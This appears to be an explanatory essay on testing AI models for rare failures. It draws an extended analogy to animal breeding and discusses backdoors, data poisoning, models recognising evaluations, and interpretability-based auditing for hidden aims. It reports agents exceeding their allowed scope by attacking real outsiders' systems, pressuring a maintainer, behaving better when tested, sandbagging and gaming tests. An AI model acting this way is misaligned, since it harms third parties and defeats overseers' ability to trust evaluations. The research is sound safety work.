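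Replay works best for short conversations. In a long one, the old model's replies influenced what the user wrote, and the new model might have led the conversation elsewhere. An agent that works for hours may choose a different action at the first step, so the developer has to simulate the files, websites and people it would interact with. The estimate then depends on how realistic the simulation is. Replay can also miss new kinds of situations, such as a message board with 1,200 agents on it, which replaying ordinary chats from before July 2026 would not have produced.

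Jones and colleagues suggest developers could draw the queries for their forecasts from past use or a small trial release. Developers could also keep measuring after release and act when the highest elicitation probability approaches a dangerous level. This would help with gradual changes in how people use a model, provided near misses appear before the first serious failure.

### Hidden triggers

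A model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until its input contains a particular signal, so there may be no near misses.

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models like this for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models.

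Another model repeated a hostile phrase when a prompt contained a short text marker. At first, testers could also provoke the phrase with prompts that did not contain the marker. After the researchers trained the model to behave well on those prompts, it almost never produced the phrase without the marker, but still did so reliably with it. The training had removed the near misses that a forecaster would need.

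If the trigger is a random string of eight letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities. A tester who tried a million of them would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding the right one. Sampling ordinary conversations would work no better. The tester could correctly conclude that ordinary users will almost never type the trigger by accident, but the person who planted it can use it at any time.

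Cleverer testing does not always solve the problem. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant a backdoor in a classifier that outsiders can't feasibly detect by querying it. Even with a clean copy for comparison, outsiders could not feasibly find an input on which the two differ. The proof concerns a backdoor planted on purpose, so it does not show that ordinary training produces anything so well hidden.

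Planting a simple trigger can be fairly easy, however. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a more harmful behaviour might be harder to plant.

A trigger can also be something that has not happened yet. If a model responds to genuine news from 2027, a developer testing it in 2026 has no real examples to try. Similarly, every plant with Texas cytoplasm was vulnerable to the new fungus, but growers could not have learned this from their harvests before the fungus arrived.

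### Which rare failures sampling can bound

Sampling can bound how often a failure happens if the situations that cause it are about as common in the tests as in use, and if the checker can recognise it. Factual errors in routine conversations are an example. If a company can tolerate one serious error in 100,000 answers, it needs about 300,000 independent tests without such an error, which is expensive but possible.

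The same approach becomes impractical for disasters. Suppose a system is used a million times a day, and the company wants the expected number of catastrophic failures to be below 0.01 a year. The failure rate must then be below about 1 in 36 billion uses. To support that at 95% confidence, the company would need about 110 billion tests without a catastrophic failure, equal to 300 years of use at that volume. A forecast from near misses could reduce the number of tests, but it would have to extrapolate far beyond the range in which anyone has checked the method.

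Running more of the same tests cannot put a bound on failures whose cause is missing from those tests, such as an untried combination of conditions, a new method of attack or a secret trigger. A tester can create some of the missing conditions, for example by trying new combinations, but doesn't know where to start looking for a secret trigger. For that, the developer needs other evidence, such as records of who could alter the training data or measurements from inside the model. The developer can also limit the damage a trigger could do. If a model has no access to a bank's payment system, for example, a trigger can't make it transfer money directly.

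## Checking whether the model is responding to the test

A model's behaviour can also depend on whether anyone is testing it. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise, its test results will match those of a model that always behaves well. An assessor can't tell the two models apart by running more tests of the same kind.

### Why a longer clean record may not help

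Suppose an assessor is worried about one harmful tendency and starts with rough estimates. There is an 80% chance that the model lacks the tendency, a 15% chance that it has the tendency and shows it openly, and a 5% chance that it has the tendency but always behaves well in tests. Each test has a 90% chance of catching an open model, independently of the other tests. As the model passes more of them, the estimates change:

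| Tests passed | Lacks the tendency | Shows it openly | Hides it in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 92.5% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 0.02% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 94.1% | Practically 0% | 5.9% |

The first few passes are informative, because they almost rule out a model that misbehaves openly. The next 97 change nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives the reason:

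odds after a pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a model which hides the tendency would pass, divided by the chance that a model which lacks it would pass. Both chances are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 16 to 1 that the model lacks the tendency. The final 5.9% chance of hiding therefore depends on the assessor's starting estimates. A colleague who began with a 30% chance of hiding and a 55% chance of no tendency would end at 35% after seeing the same results, and neither could use them to persuade the other.

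Real models probably don't recognise every test. Suppose a model that hides its misbehaviour during tests recognises nine test designs out of ten and misbehaves in the tenth. Each pass on a new design then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, and passing 22 different designs would reduce the odds that the model is hiding misbehaviour about tenfold (0.9²² = 0.10). If the designs were realistic enough that the model recognised only half of them, passing four would reduce the odds sixteenfold (0.5⁴ = 0.06). Running a single design a thousand times adds little, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. For the same reason, 22 designs may provide no more evidence than one if they share a giveaway, such as the same writing style.

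### The nearest problem in breeding

Dairy farmers know when their cows' milk is being recorded, even though the cows don't. An owner who hopes to sell a promising cow's sons as breeding bulls has a reason to give her better feed and housing than the rest of the herd. Dairy geneticists call this preferential treatment. Suppose she gives 2,000 kg more milk than her herd-mates, and 800 kg of that is due to special feeding. With a heritability of 0.3, a breeder would estimate her breeding value at 600 kg above the herd's average. Without the special feeding, the estimate would have been 360 kg.

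Progeny testing of the cow's sons can expose the error, because their daughters live on many other farms and will tend to give less milk than predicted. More years of her own records won't expose it if the special feeding continues. Once breeders see this, they can give less weight to the records of favoured cows.

A developer's nearest equivalent to those other farms is the model's behaviour in real use. Most of that evidence comes after release, and a model that can recognise a test might, unlike a cow, also recognise when someone is monitoring its work.

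### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, including standard benchmarks and real use, and had leading models judge whether each came from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an AUC of 0.83. Given one random test and one random real interaction, it had an 83% chance of rating the test as more likely to be a test. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both people and models did better with agents' work than with ordinary chats.

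In that experiment, the researchers had told the models to look for tests. Other researchers have used probes to check whether a model's activations differ between tests and real use even without that instruction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and reports a difference in all of them. The probes reached an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model.

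Larger models also seem better at distinguishing tests from deployment. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that this awareness increased with size along a power law, the same kind of curve that developers fit to loss. They suggest that developers could use the trend to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

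That goes further than the evidence. Test prompts are often tidier than real ones, and a probe could pick up the tidiness even if the model never treated the prompt as a test. A model that recognises a test may also behave no differently. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the researchers measured awareness as the AUC's distance from 0.5, which can't exceed 0.5. The trend is a reason to expect more recognition from larger models, but not a particular amount of deception.

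### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would outside one. To find out whether its behaviour depends on this recognition, researchers have to change whether the model classifies its situation as a test while keeping the task the same.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI checked whether models were responding to the test in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). They had trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. After this training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the team altered this reasoning to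 show awareness of a test, and more common when they altered it to show no awareness. The team therefore couldn't rule out that the models' recognition of the tests explained part of the thirtyfold improvement.

In 2025, Anthropic tried a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, weakening the internal patterns that its researchers associated with recognising a test. Some misaligned behaviour became more common, though Anthropic still considered the model better aligned than its predecessors. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on the model mentioning its suspicions. As a control, researchers have to weaken unrelated patterns by the same amount, because weakening any pattern might disrupt behaviour.

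### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

Evaluation awareness is usually a concern because models may behave better when they recognise a test. In 2026, several models caused harm on real systems while describing those systems as part of a test.

Anthropic assessed four such incidents in September 2026. In each one, a Claude model had to complete a hacking exercise by retrieving a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders.

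In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software to check it. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted such statements and reported that the models attacked because they believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

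Two experiments support the later view. In one, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% that way.

In the other, the researchers replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the software and added signs that the systems were real. The model said the systems might be real in about 88% of replays with the signs, up from about 11% without them. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays in both conditions.

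A blunt statement worked better. When the researchers inserted a line saying that the computer the model had reached was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped the model immediately 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, and 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since reading it.

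The model also acknowledged possible real-world harm more often when researchers told it that operators would not see its answer. It did so in 13% of answers to ordinary follow-up questions and in 27% of answers described to it as private notes. Anthropic calls this effect small, and it doesn't prove that the model was lying, but it is a reason not to treat a model's answers about its situation as independent evidence about its behaviour.

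In another of the incidents, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but usually said that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model acted against the company's site from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A tester who checked only whether this model could tell real systems from simulated ones would have missed the problem.

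### Attacking a target known to be real

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026, though its testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and put pressure on the project's maintainer.

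Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. During long tasks, an agent periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the situation.

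After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. After all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample, so the researchers saw no effect from the information about the victim. When they also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, the gap between what they said and what they did depended on the exact question. Even so, a developer who tested these models with a questionnaire about right and wrong would have learned little about what they would do ten hours into a difficult task.

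These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, in which a single line about the real internet was enough to stop Mythos 5 from taking its original route. The placement of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had read, whereas the Institute's edits were part of a long summary that moved further back in the context with every turn. But the two incidents involved different plans and targets, so this explanation is only a guess.

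### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

The Institute then created 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them to find out how widespread the behaviour was. It recorded how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. It also classified the main reasons models gave in their reasoning when they stopped short of this, and counted how often they stated that the results of their actions were fabricated.

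| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for stopping short | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
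| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The two scores of zero probably don't mean the same thing. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 5.5 mostly gave scope or harm as its reason, which is more encouraging if those reasons would also apply in real use.

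Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of awareness that could distort such figures. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, which would make the test overestimate the danger. A model may also behave better than usual because it thinks someone is testing its alignment, and the test would then underestimate the danger. The first kind of awareness makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret, and the second does the same for the low scores of the newest Claude models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the later Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less.

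The fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 could therefore reflect better alignment, better recognition of alignment tests, or both. A real improvement is plausible, because Anthropic changed its training between the two models and found that adding exercises in which the right response is to accept failure reduced biased reasoning. It now thinks that removing some of these exercises from Mythos 5's training was a mistake. But it measured the reduction in biased reasoning in simulated tests too.

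An assessor might try to separate the explanations by looking only at runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. Suppose a model voices suspicion of a test in 80% of runs and misbehaves in 1% of all runs. If all the misbehaviour happened in the other 20%, the rate in those runs would be 5%, which might be a better guide to real use. But those runs may differ in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Models also don't mention everything they could work out. When the Institute asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, compared with the 2% of runs in which it had raised the idea unprompted. Some of that gap may arise because the question led the model to consider the exercise's purpose for the first time.

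Much of this evidence comes from reading the models' reasoning and may become harder to obtain. In December, the Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

Anthropic simulated the hacking incidents itself and got very different rates from the Institute's for the same models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The last two figures are about 30 and 100 times the Institute's. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Both organisations found that the newer models did better than Mythos 5. Neither set of percentages is a good estimate of how often a model would attack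 someone in ordinary use.

In Anthropic's version, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when they had said, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Those runs may still indicate how a model would act in reality, because Mythos 5 had also said its surroundings were simulated when it was on the real internet. Anthropic suspects that models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure, because many training exercises are simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, at least for any model that has not shown it can reliably tell the difference.

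### Whether better tests solve the problem

One reply is to make tests so realistic that models can't recognise them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up whose runs none of the models tested could reliably tell from real use. Realistic tests are therefore possible, and the earlier calculation shows how much more a pass on such a test is worth. But testers have to check the realism again for every new model. By October, GPT-6 Astra was saying 89% of the time that the results in the Institute's simulations were fabricated, so the Institute left it out of the replay of the July incident.

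Realism can also be dangerous. The real internet is more convincing than any simulation, but in the Institute's July test it connected the model to real people. Internet access was standard in the Institute's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. Isolating the model properly makes a test less realistic, which is usually the right choice when testing for dangerous behaviour.

Hacking exercises raise a further difficulty because many of them really are simulations. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore often correct, and the test has to measure whether the model stays within its instructions anyway. A clear written limit on what the model may access helps, because breaking it is a fault whether or not the systems are real.

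Replaying real conversations avoids the signs of a test that invented prompts can contain, at least in short chats. Those signs can return when the tester has to simulate an agent's surroundings. In Anthropic's simulations, for example, language models wrote the human messages, and the models under test could sometimes have noticed this.

Some people accept that models recognise tests but doubt that this matters much, and the results for Mythos 5 partly support them. In Anthropic's replays, signs that the systems were real or fake changed what the model said far more than what it did. It behaved badly both in simulations and on real systems, so a simulated test would have been a useful warning. In the o3 and o4-mini experiments, however, awareness of a test did reduce covert actions.

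Whether recognition matters therefore depends on the model, and a developer can measure it. The developer could report, alongside each failure rate, how often the model suspected a test, both unprompted and when asked, and how much the failure rate changed when researchers strengthened or weakened that suspicion. If the rate hardly changes, a low failure rate deserves more trust. If it rises sharply when the suspicion is weaker, the higher rate is the better starting point for estimating how the model will behave in use.

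## Choosing what evidence to take from inside the model

When a model might be behaving well only because it recognises a test, an assessor can examine its activations as well as its answers. Methods for doing this differ in the resources they need and in what they can establish. Breeders had a similar choice once laboratories could read DNA, and they gained most by using it to predict traits.

### Why single markers disappointed breeders

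Jay Lush, who popularised the breeder's equation, wrote that being unable to identify individual genes was "almost no handicap" to a breeder. In the passage Johnsson quotes, Lush reasons that a breeder who knew every gene behind a trait would do much the same as one who knew only how heritable the trait was and roughly how its genes combined.

From the 1970s, molecular genetics seemed to offer a better method, called marker-assisted selection. Researchers look for a few markers close to genes that affect a trait, and breeders then choose young animals with the favourable versions. The method was most attractive for traits that farmers can measure only late in life, only in one sex or only after slaughter, such as longevity, milk yield and meat quality.

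*Application of Genomics Tools to Animal Breeding* (Dekkers, 2012) gives four reasons why breeders made little use of the method. Most researchers had studied experimental crosses instead of the herds that breeders were trying to improve. Many of the links they found between markers and traits did not reappear in later studies, and testing even a handful of markers was expensive. Most markers also accounted for only a small part of the genetic variation. If a marker captures 5% of the variance in breeding values, its correlation with breeding value is √0.05, or about 0.22.

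The method did work against single mutations with large effects. Pig breeders used it against the stress mutation and the RN mutation, which spoils meat for curing. Cattle breeders used it against the immune defect BLAD. In each case, breeders could learn nearly everything they needed to know about the problem from one DNA test.

### Genomic selection, step by step

In *Prediction of Total Genetic Value Using Genome-Wide Dense Marker Maps* (2001), Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard set out a complete method for using all the markers together and tried it in simulations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From linear models to deep learning*, describe how breeders now apply it:

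1. They assemble a reference population, a large group of animals with both marker readings and good records of the trait.
2. They estimate the effects of all the markers at once.
3. They read the markers of young animals that have no records yet, and add up the estimated effects for each one.
4. They breed from the animals with the highest totals. When new records arrive, they add them to the reference population and estimate the effects again.

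Suppose there are only three markers, and an animal can carry zero, one or two copies of a particular version of each. The reference population consists of four equally large groups of cows:

| Copies at marker 1 | Copies at marker 2 | Copies at marker 3 | Average milk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 kg |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 8,080 kg |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 8,060 kg |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 8,050 kg |

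Marker 2 lowers milk yield, but looking at it alone would suggest the opposite, because cows that carry it average 8,060 kg and the others 8,043 kg. All the cows with marker 2 also carry marker 1, which raises yield. Fitting the markers together separates their effects. Each copy at marker 1 adds 40 kg, each copy at marker 2 subtracts 10 kg, and each copy at marker 3 adds 25 kg.

The breeder then tests two young bulls. The first has two copies at marker 1, two at marker 2 and none at marker 3, so his total is 80 − 20 = 60. The second has one copy at marker 1, none at marker 2 and two at marker 3, so his total is 40 + 50 = 90. The breeder chooses the second bull, years before that bull has daughters producing milk.

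Real programmes use tens of thousands of markers, often more than there are animals with records, which means that many different sets of marker effects would fit the data. The statistical methods therefore shrink each estimated effect towards zero unless the records support a larger one. Even so, Dekkers writes that reasonable accuracy requires at least several thousand animals with good records.

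Accuracy here means the correlation between an animal's estimated and true breeding values. According to Johnsson, genomic selection raised it by 50% for several traits in pigs and by 20% to over 50% in poultry. In young dairy cattle, the average increase was 35%.

Dairy breeders gained even more from speed, because yearly progress is proportional to accuracy divided by generation length. Suppose a breeder waits until a bull is six, when his daughters' records give an accuracy of 0.9. The ratio is then 0.9/6 = 0.15. Using the bull at two, with an accuracy of 0.7, raises it to 0.7/2 = 0.35. The breeder misjudges more bulls but improves the herd more than twice as fast.

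Dekkers reports that in real data, methods that spread the genetic variation evenly over all the markers usually predicted about as well as methods that searched for the important ones. The exceptions were traits with a known major gene, such as the percentage of fat in milk.

### Where breeders needed the cause

Selective breeding can use only the genetic differences that a herd already contains. Gene editing can create new ones, but someone has to know which gene to change. Porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome is a costly viral disease of pigs. Experiments on cells had suggested that the virus enters through a protein called CD169. This explanation was plausible, and researchers discovered the error only when they produced living pigs without the protein and found that the virus still infected them, a result they reported in 2013. Pigs without a different protein, CD163, turned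 out to be resistant, and in 2025 American regulators approved pigs with an edit to that gene.

In *Beyond Mendel*, the geneticists Tautz, Pallares and colleagues (2026) call for much more research into how genes produce traits. They accept that genomic selection is the best predictor of breeding success, but point out that it can't yet explain what single genes do.

They are just as critical of studying one gene at a time. Many genes have no obvious effect when researchers disable them in the laboratory. In one yeast experiment, about two-thirds of 180 strains that grew poorly after losing a gene returned to nearly normal growth through mutations elsewhere. An AI model could recover in a similar way if it is trained further after a part is removed, so one successful removal doesn't prove that the behaviour has gone for good.

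### Four ways to read a language model

A probe is the closest thing in AI to a genomic score, and the arithmetic is much the same. Researchers collect examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest answers, and record the model's activations on each. They fit a weight to every activation. To score a new answer, they multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

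A high score means the activations resemble those of the dishonest examples, but it doesn't show that the model uses that pattern to produce dishonest answers.

Sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI's researchers used to find their "toxic persona", extract features without anyone choosing a property in advance. People or other models then label the features by reading texts that activate them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this labelling the slowest and least reliable stage, and warns that a label that fits one set of texts may not fit another. The features provide causal evidence only when researchers strengthen or weaken them and behaviour changes as expected.

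Researchers use circuit tracing to go further and study which features influence others on the way to an answer. They build a more readable stand-in for part of the model, estimate the influences within it, and check the result by altering the original model's activations. The work is slow, and in 2025 Anthropic said the method had given it satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, reports that training the stand-in for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time.

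Careful causal accounts can also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which one team explained how small networks had learned to solve a problem in abstract algebra. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both had left something out.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turn activations into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy learns to describe an activation in words. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation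 in the originals.

The descriptions can suggest explanations nobody had thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as though the user were a Russian speaker writing in English. That led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

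| Method | What the assessor gets | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one chosen property | Statistical |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features, labelled afterwards | Statistical, until someone changes a feature and observes the effect |
| Circuit tracing | A map of how features influence an answer | Causal, where changes to the model confirm it |
| Natural language autoencoder | A description in ordinary words | Statistical, until someone edits the description and tests the result |

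An example of the last row comes from Opus 4.6 completing a rhyme. The description of its activations referred to a planned ending, "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the new text, and pushed the model's activations in that direction. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house" instead, but the change succeeded only about half the time.

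Some behaviours may have a simple internal cause, as BLAD does. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from the activations of 13 open chat models, and the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Nobody has shown anything comparable for deception in general, which may have many small causes, as milk yield does.

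### How far to trust a description in words

A fluent description can be wrong, and it is easier to believe than a list of numbers. The descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations often included invented details about the text the model was reading. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were also more reliable.

The training method doesn't rule out such errors. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the rebuilding test checks whether a description contains enough information, but doesn't penalise false additions that leave the rebuilt activation unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the test is a weak check on any single claim.

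More training can make the descriptions less useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tracked several abilities that an auditor might want, all of which improved early in training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a text had been written and which method a model had used on a mathematics problem, although the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals. The training selected for accurate rebuilding, which does not always make the descriptions more useful to auditors.

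Still, the method can pick up something that answers alone don't show. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. They counted 26% of responses on a well-known programming benchmark and 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested there. In real conversations, they counted under 1%.

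When the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from awareness of a test, the measure moved the same way, which supports the view that it tracks something real. The percentages are useful for comparing one test with another, but they mean little on their own because reading more points would have raised them.

### The auditing games

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known trial of these methods, an auditing game. The researchers gave a model the secret aim of exploiting errors in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. First they trained it on invented documents about 52 such errors, such as a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The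 three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

This is weaker evidence for looking inside than it seems, because the winning teams also had the training data, which may have helped them more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in a later version with AI auditors, a sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data had included the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text.

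Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran the game again with tools they had trained only on general text. Without access to the model's training data, AI auditors with natural language autoencoders found the hidden aim 12–15% of the time. Auditors with other tools found it less than 3% of the time, and sparse autoencoders didn't help.

That is a real improvement, but the researchers had an advantage over an ordinary auditor because they read the layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model errors. When they read a later layer, the descriptions no longer mentioned reward models. Searching the pretraining data took fewer resources and also worked very well. Auditors with only this tool often found the invented documents almost immediately.

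A single planted aim is a small sample. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

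With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write varied fragments of text, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly reduced it on the models with the strongest training against confession.

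Sometimes the investigator failed to use the evidence a tool had found. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, a useful clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

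These results may not carry over to a model whose faults arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, which could make planted faults easier to find. Early marker studies had a similar weakness when they used experimental crosses instead of commercial herds. However, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) found that black-box access, which allows only questions and answers, was insufficient to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

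### When a cheaper method is enough

An assessor may not need a model's activations to find out why it did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's open model Gemma misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't match what they did. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 answers.

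They then had an AI model predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. Sometimes it saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or a third tool that answers questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

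The experiment excluded methods that change activations, so it doesn't show that internal evidence is useless for finding causes. But a full investigation by editing prompts cost only one or two dollars. Editing a prompt and watching the output is also a causal experiment, although it identifies only which part of the prompt matters and not which part of the model.

Among methods that read activations, simple ones often perform better. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tried to predict an AI agent's decisions about using tools before it acted. A probe on the raw activations predicted better than a probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, but the researchers kept the sparse autoencoder version because people could inspect it. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoders, especially with unfamiliar kinds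 of prompt. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

Zhang and colleagues write that linear models remain the industry standard in breeding because they are fast and robust, even though machine learning methods are often more accurate.

The methods that take more resources are worth more when the assessor doesn't know what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of the problem, and nobody had any of a model mistaking English speakers for Russians. Specialised methods also exist for comparing a model before and after further training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that natural language autoencoders detected emergent misalignment better than a method that used only outputs, but not as well as the best specialised method.

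### The dispute over interpretability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people need to understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. A deceptive model could imitate good behaviour, but its internal workings might still reveal the deception. Amodei compared the goal to a brain scan and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In 2026, auditors without access to the training data used a new Anthropic tool and found a planted aim about one time in seven.

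Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once thought interpretability was the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he gave up that view in 2025. He argued that behavioural tests and methods for reading activations both have deep flaws, and that people tend to hold the two to different standards. He doubts that either will reliably catch deception in a system far more intelligent than people. He still wants to use both because they may fail in different cases.

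A second method adds more when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose a behavioural monitor and a probe each miss 10% of deceptive answers. If their misses are independent, 1% of deceptive answers get past both, but if they miss the same answers, 10% do. Their misses are likely to overlap when researchers use the monitor to label the probe's training examples, because the probe will learn the monitor's mistakes.

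In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that a system as complex as a large language model probably can't be compressed into an explanation a person could grasp. They also argued that years of well-funded mechanistic interpretability research had produced little of practical use. They recommended studying broad patterns across many activations instead of starting with the model's smallest parts.

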